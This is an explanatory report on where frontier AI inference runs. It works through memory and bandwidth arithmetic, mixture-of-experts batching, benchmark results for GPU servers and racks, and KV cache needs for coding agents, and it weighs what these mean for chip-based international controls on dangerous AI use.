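# Whether frontier AI inference is recentralizing or dispersing

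## What it takes to run a model, and three ways to measure concentration

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or a computer program. Training creates the model. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, training uses thousands of specialized chips for months. Inference happens every time someone uses the model, and it can run anywhere that has a copy of the model and a large enough machine.

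Where inference runs has been changing in two directions at once. The largest models, and the newest ways of serving them, are cheapest to run in very large data centers. Other techniques shrink models or spread them over a few linked computers, so that equipment for a home or office can run them. The balance matters to anyone who hopes to control dangerous uses of AI by controlling chips, because an inspector can find a data center but has little hope of finding every powerful desktop.

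### Weights, tokens and the two phases of a request

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fairly short program for combining them. Training sets these numbers, and inference uses them without changing them. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words.

A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model takes in the whole input in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and each new token requires another full pass. To avoid redoing work at every step, the machine stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in the KV cache, named after the "keys" and "values" it holds. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook that belongs to a single request, gains one entry per token, and is reread in full at each decode step.

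Three properties of the machine matter, and people often confuse them. Memory capacity is how many bytes the machine can hold. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move from memory to the processor. Computing speed is how many arithmetic operations the processor performs per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that computing speed limits prefill while bandwidth limits decode. In prefill, the processor fetches a weight and applies it to every token of the input. In decode, it fetches the same weight but does only one multiplication and one addition with it, for a single token.

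*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary desktop or server processor can perform about a trillion operations per second but read only about 50 gigabytes (GB) per second from memory. To stay busy, it needs to perform 20 operations for each byte it reads. Decode with 4-bit weights requires only four operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle about four-fifths of the time.

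The two limits also have visibly separate effects when a manufacturer improves one more than the other. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) compares two generations of the company's Mac Studio desktop. The newer one has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and produces its first token up to 4.6 times sooner. Its bandwidth rose much less, from 819 GB to 1.2 terabytes (TB) per second, and its writing speed rose only 1.6-fold. Because the phases benefit from different hardware, many data centers run them on separate groups of chips, while a personal computer often has to run both, according to *HyPAIC* (2026).

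### Two formulas

How much memory the weights need is simple arithmetic:

memory for weights, in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient example because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025 and documented its design. It has 671 billion parameters (*LLMs4All*, 2025). The weights take up 1,342 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 671 GB at 8 bits, and about 336 GB at 4 bits. Storing the weights with fewer bits, called quantization, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

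NVIDIA is the largest maker of AI chips. Its current data-center chip, the Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work), has 288 GB of memory. The product page for NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a high-end gaming card, lists 32 GB. So even at 4 bits, DeepSeek-R1 is too large to fit in one Rubin GPU's memory, and it would fill the memory of more than ten gaming cards.

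The formula gives a minimum. For Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Apple's engineers worked with, it predicts 408 GB at 4 bits, but the actual figure was about 493 GB. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors alongside the weights, and engineers often leave sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The KV cache needs additional memory, though for some models it is small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek's design, or about 7 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens.

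Speed depends on a different count of parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model (MoE): most of it consists of many sub-networks, the "experts", and only a few of them work on any one token. NVIDIA describes the selection as eight experts out of a pool of 256. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which documents the design that R1 shares, counts 37 billion parameters in use per token. These are the active parameters. All 671 billion still have to stay in memory, since the next token may call for any of the experts, but the processor only has to read 37 billion of them to write one token. That gives a ceiling on decode speed for a single user:

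tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

*Draft & Verify* (2023) called this ratio a "hard ceiling" for models that use all their parameters on every token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes 14 GB. An NVIDIA A100, an older data-center chip, reads 2,039 GB per second, so each token needs about 7 milliseconds and one user gets at most about 145 tokens per second.

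DeepSeek-R1's active parameters take up 37 GB at 8 bits and 18.5 GB at 4 bits. The Rubin chip reads 19.2 TB per second. The gaming card reads 1.79 TB per second, according to TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. With these figures, the two formulas give the following results.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Rubin GPU | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip or card | 288 GB | 32 GB |
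| Number needed for the weights at 8 bits | 3 | 21 |
| Number needed for the weights at 4 bits | 2 | 11 |
| Decode ceiling at 8 bits, tokens per second | 519 | 48 |
| Decode ceiling at 4 bits, tokens per second | 1,038 | 97 |

The ceilings assume that the chips work one after another, each reading its own part of the model at its own bandwidth. They also leave out the KV cache and any delay between chips. Even so, the gaming card is clearly limited by its memory capacity. Its bandwidth would be ample if the card could hold the model, because the MoE design uses only some of its parameters for each token. If every token needed all 671 billion parameters, the same bandwidth at 4 bits would allow about five tokens per second instead of 97.

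Real machines run below their theoretical speed, and the gap is widest on fast ones. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user on four NVIDIA chips. With one of these models and a short context, the L4 reached about 81% of its theoretical speed, while the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27%. Part of the loss came from the time the host computer needs to launch each small piece of work, which matters much more on a fast chip than on a slow one. After tuning, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token with 4-bit weights, and the H100 took 11.8 with 16-bit weights. The smaller weights gave the L4 an advantage, but the comparison still suggests that a lone user gets much less out of an expensive chip than its specifications imply.

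Generation can exceed this ceiling if a procedure that needs little compute drafts several tokens ahead and the full model then checks them all in one pass. A single reading of the weights can then yield more than one token. *Draft & Verify* proposes one such method, and DeepSeek built another into its own model. The formula is therefore best read as a limit on passes through the model per second.

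### Splitting a model over several chips

A model that overflows one chip has to run on several, and engineers divide it in three ways:

- By layers (pipeline parallelism): a model is a stack of layers, and each chip holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next chip.
- By slicing each layer (tensor parallelism): every chip holds a piece of every layer, and the chips work on the same token at the same time and combine their partial results.
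- By experts (expert parallelism): each chip holds a few of the experts of an MoE model, and tokens travel to whichever chips hold the experts they need.

For a single user, dividing by layers adds capacity but not speed, because only one chip works at a time. Slicing combines the bandwidth of all the chips but puts a heavy load on the links between them. In the model from Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the chips have to combine results four times per layer, and the waiting grows with the number of chips until adding another one slows the output. Division by experts works best in large installations that serve many users at once.

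### Why sharing makes tokens cheap

Serving one user at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In the A100 example, bandwidth limits one user to 145 tokens per second, while the chip's arithmetic could support on the order of 10,000. Batching uses more of that capacity by processing many requests at once, so the machine fetches each weight once and applies it to all of them.

Erdil's simplest case, a model without experts on one chip and with short contexts, shows how far this goes. The chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

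- reading time, p × N ÷ (b × B)
- arithmetic time, 2 × N ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bandwidth and C the computing speed. As the batch grows, the reading time per token shrinks and the arithmetic time per token stays constant. The two are equal at a batch of p × C ÷ (2 × B), which is about 153 requests for the A100 at 16 bits. An extra user costs almost nothing until the batch reaches that size, after which extra users make everyone wait longer and tokens get no cheaper.

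*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds the same effect in one part of a model, the matrix that turns the final result into a choice of token. Processing 256 requests together in a data center, instead of one on a personal device, reduces the work of reading that matrix about 256-fold per request.

Requests in a batch can't share reads of the KV cache, because each has its own, so long contexts reduce the saving from batching. At shorter contexts, batching favors operators who can keep a large batch full, which a person with a desktop can't do.

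### Open and closed weights

Running a model also requires a copy of its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model is reachable only through servers that its developer controls or authorizes. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directs readers to Hugging Face, a public repository, and gives the commands for downloading and running the model.

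The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or close the customer's account. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the machine makes those decisions, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, concludes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. An earlier update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A closed model can also escape its developer's control if someone steals the weights, which can be small enough to copy onto a single drive. DeepSeek-R1's weights, for example, would fit on an ordinary consumer drive at 4 bits per parameter.

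### Minimum hardware, cost per token, share of inference

"Is inference concentrating?" can be a question about any of three quantities, which need not move together.

Minimum hardware is the least equipment on which a given model runs at a usable speed. That speed depends on the use. Someone chatting with a model wants at least reading speed, while a program that works overnight can run more slowly. Developers may also suggest far more equipment than the minimum. DeepSeek's published example for R1 uses 16 H800 data-center chips. Yet Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that the complete DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size, runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with one consumer GPU. The server costs about $10,000, which is cheap by data-center standards. No consumer GPU can hold the model, so most of the weights must sit in the server's ordinary memory. Even at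 4 bits, 20 tokens per second means reading 370 GB per second, about seven times what the ordinary processor described earlier can manage, so the server is not comparable to a household PC.

Cost per token is how much it costs to produce one token of output at a given kind of site. Comparing kinds of site on this measure shows where inference is cheapest, and so where people who care about price will tend to send their work.

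Share of inference is the fraction of all model output that a given kind of site actually produces. Price affects it, but so do privacy, convenience, habit and the law.

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. It counts only the price of the hardware and assumes that the hardware runs without pause for three years, or about 95 million seconds. At first the model needs a $100,000 server. A single user gets 50 tokens per second from it, at a cost of $21 per million tokens. A data center serves 40 users on the same server at 25 tokens per second each, for about $1 per million. Two years later, a compressed version of the model runs on a $10,000 desktop at 20 tokens per second, for $5.30 per million. By then the data center has bought a $3 million rack that serves 8,000 users at 40 tokens per second each, for 10 cents per million.

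| Invented example | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hardware | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per million tokens, one user on that hardware | $21 | $5.30 |
| Cost per million tokens, data center | $1 | $0.10 |
| Data centers' share of inference | 97% | 99% |

The data center's price advantage has grown from about 20-fold to about 50-fold, and its share of inference has also risen, so inference is centralizing in economic terms. But the minimum hardware needed to run the model now costs a tenth of what it did, which lowers the cost of running it where nobody can watch by the same factor.

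That is why an international limit on dangerous inference depends mainly on the minimum hardware needed to run a model. The limit fails if even one determined group can run the banned inference in secret, and such a group will pay 50 times the market price to do so. If data centers have a 99% share of inference, inspectors there would see nearly all ordinary use. But we can infer very little from that share about the remaining 1%, where people with something to hide would probably be.

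Existing proposals mostly work at a much larger scale. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, to activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. They note that checking smaller uses could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. They also concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

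That concession matters because the usefulness of chip controls depends on how many tokens a catastrophe requires. The desktop in the example generates about 1.7 million tokens a day. If causing a catastrophe takes a billion tokens a day, the group needs almost 600 desktops, at nearly $6 million, a purchase large enough for chip controls to catch. If a few million tokens of expert help are enough, the group needs only one or two. The number of tokens required probably differs between, say, a mass disinformation campaign and help with a single weapon.

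The other condition is possession of the weights. While a dangerous model stays closed and its developer's security holds, the desktop is useless to the group however cheap it gets, so the weights are what need guarding. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features built into chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between them, might let inspectors confirm that a model's weights remain encrypted and readable only on other chips with the same protections. Such checks could cover even small-scale use of a frontier model, but they can't secure a model that is already available for download. The only physical barrier to using that model is the minimum hardware needed to run it.

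## DeepSeek's models on 96 GPUs and on 72-GPU racks: why large installations are cheaper

DeepSeek-R1's weights fit on two or three of NVIDIA's newest chips, but DeepSeek has served its models from groups of 144 chips because this costs less per token. Running more requests at once lowers a mixture-of-experts model's cost per token, and the savings continue up to far larger batches than they do for an ordinary model. For a while, only very large installations could hold such batches, but newer chips with more memory have started to change that.

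### How a batch spreads over 256 experts

The 256 experts in DeepSeek's design are 256 per layer. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have experts, each with its own set. That makes 14,848 experts of about 44 million parameters each, and together they hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. For every token, each of these layers picks eight of its 256 experts. (A ninth expert works on every token, and the figures below leave it out.)

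Each layer sends every token to 8 of its 256 experts, so a batch of B tokens gives each expert B ÷ 32 tokens on average.

A single token uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer. At 8 bits per parameter, the chips read about 20 GB of expert weights and use each weight once.

With a batch of 256 tokens, the average expert gets eight. Almost every expert gets at least one, so the chips have to read all 654 GB, or 2.6 GB per token. That is only eight times less than for a single token processed alone, whereas in a model without experts the reading per token would fall 256-fold. The first few users reduce it least. Because 32 tokens choose about 163 different experts per layer, going from one user to 32 saves only about a third of the reading per token.

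With 8,192 tokens, the chips still read 654 GB, but each expert now processes 256 tokens. The amount read per token falls to 80 MB.

| Tokens in the batch | 1 | 256 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per expert | 1/32 | 8 | 256 |
| Experts read in each layer | 8 | about 256 | 256 |
| Expert weights read per token, at 8 bits | 20 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Most of an H100's arithmetic that the experts can use | 0.3% | 3% | 87% |

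The last row comes from the break-even formula in Erdil's model. An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and reads 3.35 TB per second, so it breaks even at about 295 tokens per weight. A model without experts reaches that point with about 295 requests. DeepSeek's design would need 32 times as many, or about 9,400, if tokens were spread evenly across its experts, but they aren't.

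### Why large batches called for many chips

The KV caches of all the requests in a batch share memory with the weights. If 16 H100 chips with 80 GB each hold one copy of the model, the experts alone take up 41 GB per chip. If 72 chips share the experts instead, each chip holds four experts per layer, or about 10 GB, including its share of 32 spare copies per layer for the busiest experts. The 31 GB saved on each chip can hold about 440,000 tokens of cache at DeepSeek's 70 kilobytes per token, enough for about 220 more requests of 2,000 tokens each.

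So each added chip has room for its own requests and frees room on all the others. Because each expert now sits on only one or a few chips, it receives tokens from the whole group. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that with enough chips in the group, the experts can use the hardware about as well as an ordinary model's layers do, and that engineers should then focus on the links between chips.

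The links between chips matter because each chip stores the caches for its own requests but only a few of the experts. At every expert layer, it sends each token's intermediate result, a list of about 7,000 numbers, to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then collects their outputs. Sending and collecting each take one round of traffic, so generating one token takes 116 rounds across the 58 expert layers.

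Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast this could possibly go. They assume one expert per chip, 32 tokens per chip at a time, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

time for the traffic of one layer = (1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ link bandwidth

The 9 is the eight chosen experts plus the shared one. Over InfiniBand, a common data-center network that carries 50 GB per second per chip, the traffic takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek splits each batch into two halves and computes one while the other is in transit. Even if the computing adds no time, each layer takes 242 microseconds and the whole model takes 14.8 milliseconds, which caps each user at 67 tokens per second. By the same calculation, links of 900 GB per second would raise the cap to about 1,200 tokens per second.

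Zhao and colleagues call the second figure purely theoretical, and measured speeds on such links have stayed well below it. But the calculation explains why NVIDIA began to sell whole racks as single machines. In the GB200 NVL72, 72 chips share links of 900 GB per second each. An ordinary server connects only eight chips this way, and traffic to the next server has to use the slow network.

### 96 H100 chips in twelve servers

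In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, reproduced DeepSeek's method with public software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes 12 servers with eight H100s each, linked by InfiniBand, with separate servers for prefill and decode. For inputs of 2,000 tokens, each prefill server processed 52,300 tokens per second and each decode server generated 22,300.

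The decode output was 5.2 times that of a baseline in which each group of 16 chips ran its own copy of the model. LMSYS attributes most of the gain to batches four times as large, which fits the memory calculation above. Each of the 72 decode chips held 256 requests, so the group had 18,432 in progress, or 576 tokens per expert. The batch was processed in two halves, so each expert handled about 288 tokens at a time, almost exactly the H100's break-even point. If each baseline chip held a quarter as many requests, each expert in the baseline handled only about 32 tokens.

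Larger groups of chips also lose more time to uneven load, because some experts receive far more tokens than others and every chip must wait for the busiest one. Copying the busiest experts and rearranging the rest raised decode output 2.5-fold. Splitting the batch to overlap communication with computation raised output by about 25% at 256 requests per chip but made decode 27% slower at 32, so it only helps when the installation is busy.

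LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged at the time. Real use would probably cost more. The team arranged the experts to suit the test traffic, since it had no data from live users. It also tested prefill and decode separately, each as if the other had unlimited capacity. With three servers on prefill and nine on decode, all twelve would stay busy only if a 2,000-token request led to an answer of about 2,560 tokens. Answers that long are plausible for a model that reasons at length, but not for one that writes short replies. Each user waited two to five seconds for the first token and then got about ten tokens per second.

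DeepSeek's own service, running under real traffic on 18 decode servers, generated 14,800 tokens per second per server with contexts of about 5,000 tokens. That is a third less than SGLang's best figure, but DeepSeek's contexts were more than twice as long.

The method also worked on other models and chips. In July 2025 a related team ran Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, on 128 H200 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 24,000 output tokens per second per decode server and a cost of about 21 cents per million. At the paper's rental price of $2.30 per chip-hour, that figure covers only the 96 chips that generate output. Including the 32 that process input raises it to 28 cents. By December, the developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, reported 2,200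 tokens per second per H200 chip for DeepSeek's models, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests on similar clusters, a gain that came entirely from software.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, serves DeepSeek-R1 on the H20, a chip that NVIDIA slowed down to satisfy US export rules. The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the speed of the H800 chips in DeepSeek's servers, but LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second per server, 39% of DeepSeek's production figure. The two services differ in other ways, but this is roughly what one would expect if decode depends mostly on memory. An export limit on computing speed seems to slow decode much less than it slows the chip's arithmetic.

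### The 72-chip rack

In June 2025, SGLang's developers got access to most of a GB200 NVL72 and used 48 of its chips for decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reports that each chip generated 7,583 tokens per second, 2.7 times the H100 result. Most of the gain could come from the newer chips rather than the rack, since each has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and more than twice the memory capacity.

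The second part of LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (September 2025) reported an increase to 13,386 output tokens per second per chip, 4.8 times the H100 result. Part of the increase came from storing the experts at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the same software reached 9,087.

*Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism*, by NVIDIA, which sells the racks, measures the benefit of linking more chips while keeping the type of chip the same. On the same rack, spreading DeepSeek-R1's experts over 32 chips instead of eight gave up to 1.8 times the output per chip, at 100 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA adds that smaller models with fewer experts gain less, because the extra traffic between chips can outweigh the benefit of each chip reading fewer weights.

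A more independent comparison comes from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. In May 2026 the firm tested DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits on the rack and on ordinary servers with eight B200 chips of the same generation, using inputs and outputs of about 1,000 tokens each. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the two at equal speed per user. The cost column uses the firm's estimates of $2.21 per chip-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers.

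| Tokens per second per user | Rack, tokens per second per chip | B200 servers, tokens per second per chip | Rack's advantage per chip | Rack's advantage in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15× | 1.01× |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35× | 1.19× |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23× | 1.96× |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39× | 3.87× |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30× | 2.91× |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30× | 1.15× |
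| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97× | 0.85× |

The rack has a large advantage only at intermediate output speeds, where it can spread its experts over 32 chips and still move data between them in time. The servers have to keep each copy of the experts within eight chips or use a network with an eighteenth of the bandwidth. The advantage shrinks when users accept slow output, because eight chips can then hold a batch big enough to stay busy. It also shrinks when users want very fast output, because batches have to be so small that spreading the experts widely gains little.

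I would not lean too hard on the 4.4.

SemiAnalysis lists no measurement of the rack between 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, so the peak at 125 comes from a curve drawn between those points. The data better support an advantage of two to three times on either side of the peak.

In the same data, filling the batch made tokens about 250 times cheaper, while the choice between rack and servers never changed the cost more than fourfold. With four users on 36 of the rack's chips, a million tokens cost $10.12, and each user got 286 tokens per second. With 16,130 users on 32 chips, a million tokens cost 4 cents, and each user got 18 tokens per second.

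Providers seem to want the middle of the range. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers spread experts across many GPUs in production, as do the more advanced companies that sell access to open-weight models.

### Vera Rubin racks and larger models

In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's racks, reported that a pre-production sample of the next one, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced ten times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek-R1. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, point out that CoreWeave used GB200 results from 2025, and that better software has since made the older rack much faster. Using GB200 results from July 2026, they find that Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about two-thirds less at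 200.

NVIDIA has since reported up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300, the rack between the two. It measured this itself in August on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 160 tokens per second per user, and says the result still awaits SemiAnalysis's review. Ratios like this can grow very large when the older machine is near its top speed. Ibarra and colleagues found this on DeepSeek-R1, where Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice the GB300's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, but 5.4 times at 300, the highest speed the GB300 could reach.

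Racks should have a larger advantage on larger models, which leave less memory for requests, and NVIDIA's figures are consistent with this. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the output per megawatt of an eight-chip H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But the H200 is an older chip, and nobody had written fast software to run Kimi K3 on it. In *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis considers the lack of software a bigger obstacle than the hardware. In the same tests, AMD's MI355X, which comes in ordinary eight-chip servers, beat the GB300 rack on output per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds.

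On long coding sessions with MiniMax M3, a 432-billion-parameter model, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than the racks, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports. This was partly because the program that assigns requests to chips couldn't keep up on the racks. Nobody had tuned wide expert parallelism for this model either, so the racks may catch up. So far, the best results have come from splitting the model over just two B300 chips, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*.

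### What one server can do alone

These are all gains in cost and speed, and none of them shows that a model needs a rack to run. The InferenceX data strongly suggest that it doesn't. In the cheapest setups, on both the rack and the B200 servers, each copy of DeepSeek-R1's experts occupied only four chips. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 84 GB on each of the four, and a GB200 chip has 186 GB. The remaining memory held about 800 requests per chip, enough to give each expert around 100 tokens at a time.

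The H100 deployments needed many chips because each H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Eight of them have 640 GB, which is too little to hold DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, and at 4 bits the weights take up less than a quarter of that.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, includes results for a B200 server working alone. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the 2026 results for DeepSeek-R1, which the following table divides by the number of chips. In the first test, all requests are available at the start and none has a deadline. The other two tests require a minimum speed for each user.

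| System | No deadline | At least 12.5 tokens per second per user | At least 67 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 B200 | 7,364 | 7,015 | no entry |
| 16 B300 | 8,567 | 5,557 | no entry |
| GB200 racks | 7,261 (288 chips) | 5,550 (288 chips) | 3,337 (72 chips) |
| GB300 racks | 9,393 (288 chips) | 7,042 (288 chips) | 3,612 (72 chips) |
| Vera Rubin rack, preview, 72 chips | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |

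The single B200 server matched four GB200 racks in performance per chip when there was no deadline and outperformed them by about a quarter at 12.5 tokens per second. Different companies submitted these systems and may have tuned some more carefully than others, and the B300 chips did somewhat worse than the racks of their own generation. Still, these results suggest that racks are unlikely to have a large advantage at low speeds. NVIDIA lists only racks at 67 tokens per second, which fits the InferenceX finding that racks are most useful when users want fairly fast output.

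In an earlier comparison, for the September 2025 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA compared the GB200 rack's 4,024 tokens per second per chip with 1,253 for an eight-chip H200 server. That threefold gap reflected both the rack and its newer chip.

A single server can also be very fast, so someone who cares more about speed than price doesn't need a rack. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that keeps the whole decode procedure running on the chips instead of launching it in thousands of small steps. The test used GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For one user with a short input, eight B200s generated 494 tokens per second, nearly twice the best result with conventional software, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. With a longer input they generated 340, compared with 181 for a GB300 rack. Other machines handled the prefill, and the decode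 server could take only one request at a time, so the tokens were expensive.

The largest open-weight models are now about as large as one server's memory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,490 GB at roughly 4 bits, some 50 GB more than eight B200s can hold. An outside estimate by Quilici and colleagues puts Anthropic's closed Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range. But Kimi K3 fits on a server with eight B300s (at least 2,160 GB) and would fit on one with eight Rubin chips (2,304 GB). So far, memory per server has roughly kept up with the size of open-weight models.

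Someone hiding such a server would get a lot of output from it. At the MLPerf rate, eight B200s generate about five billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1 output a day, which costs about $375 at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.95 per chip-hour. Matching that output would take nearly 3,000 of the desktops in the previous section's invented example. The owner has to keep thousands of requests running at once to get the full five billion tokens, but a single group can supply them all by dividing a large job among many AI agents.

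## Serving coding agents: long contexts and separate machines for reading and writing

Most of the tests in the previous section used requests of one or two thousand tokens. Coding agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to read files, run tests and edit code, send much longer requests. Each call repeats the whole session's history, so the input grows with every turn, and the machine has to hold a KV cache for all of it. In response, operators have put prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which seems to favor large installations. Model developers have also shrunk the cache, which helps small installations.

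### How much memory a long session takes

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, built its agent benchmark from recordings of agents fixing problems in public code. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns, with inputs of about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and a mean of roughly 27,000. The outputs are short, with a median of about 150 tokens, according to the company's *AA-AgentPerf*. Between turns, the agent's cache takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish, typically for about a second.

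Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. In its ordinary form, each layer has several attention units, called heads, and the cache stores a key and a value for each key-value head:

cache, in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies this to Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 2 bytes per number. Each token takes 327,680 bytes, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB and one of a million tokens takes 328 GB. The model already saves memory by having eight query heads share each key and value. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that 128,000 tokens would need about 336 GB if every query head had its own.

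DeepSeek-V3 stores something else: one short list of numbers per token and layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all its heads. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 512 numbers for this list and 64 more for the token's position. At 2 bytes each, over 61 layers:

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

This matches the 70 KB per token that Zhao and colleagues report, compared with 516 KB for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A 128,000-token context therefore takes 9 GB, and a million-token context would take 70 GB.

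The next table shows how many such contexts fit in memory once 4-bit weights are loaded. The server has eight Rubin chips with 2,304 GB of memory, and the rack has 72 with 20,736 GB. The counts are upper limits because real systems also need working memory and extra copies of some weights. Neither model accepts a million tokens, so the last two rows are hypothetical.

| | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
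|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 35 GB | 336 GB |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens, server | 54 | 218 |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens, rack | 493 | 2,268 |
| Contexts of a million tokens, server | 6 | 28 |
| Contexts of a million tokens, rack | 63 | 290 |

DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times as large as Llama-3-70B, yet the server has room for four times as many of its users.

The rack holds only about 16% more DeepSeek users per chip than the server. Its main advantage is that it uses the experts more efficiently. The rack's 2,268 concurrent requests give each expert about 71 tokens at a time, compared with about seven from the server's 218. With short requests, the cheapest setups in the previous section gave each expert around 100 tokens on just four chips. So with DeepSeek-V3's cache, long contexts restore much of the advantage of scale that larger chip memories had removed.

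### Why operators separate prefill from decode

Prefill and decode interfere when they share chips. One of LMSYS's prefill servers processed 52,300 tokens per second, so a new input of 27,000 tokens would occupy it for half a second. If the same server were also writing answers, every user on it would wait that long for the next token. An operator can shorten this wait by cutting the input into chunks and processing them between decode steps, but then each of those steps takes longer.

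Disaggregated serving avoids the conflict. One group of chips reads the input and builds the cache, then sends the cache to another group, which writes the output. *Prorsa* (2026) notes that this also lets the operator choose a different chip type, number of machines and way of splitting the model for each phase. NVIDIA's *Example Workload* describes a setup for DeepSeek-R1 that spreads the experts over four chips for prefill and 64 for decode.

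The best chips for the two phases can be quite different. An H100 uses less than 0.2% of its computing capacity for attention during decode, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). Splitwise, an early research system, therefore used H100s for prefill and older A100s for decode. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) mentions both Splitwise and NVIDIA's announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with the cheaper kind of memory found in gaming cards. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) presents a system that combines GPUs from different manufacturers.

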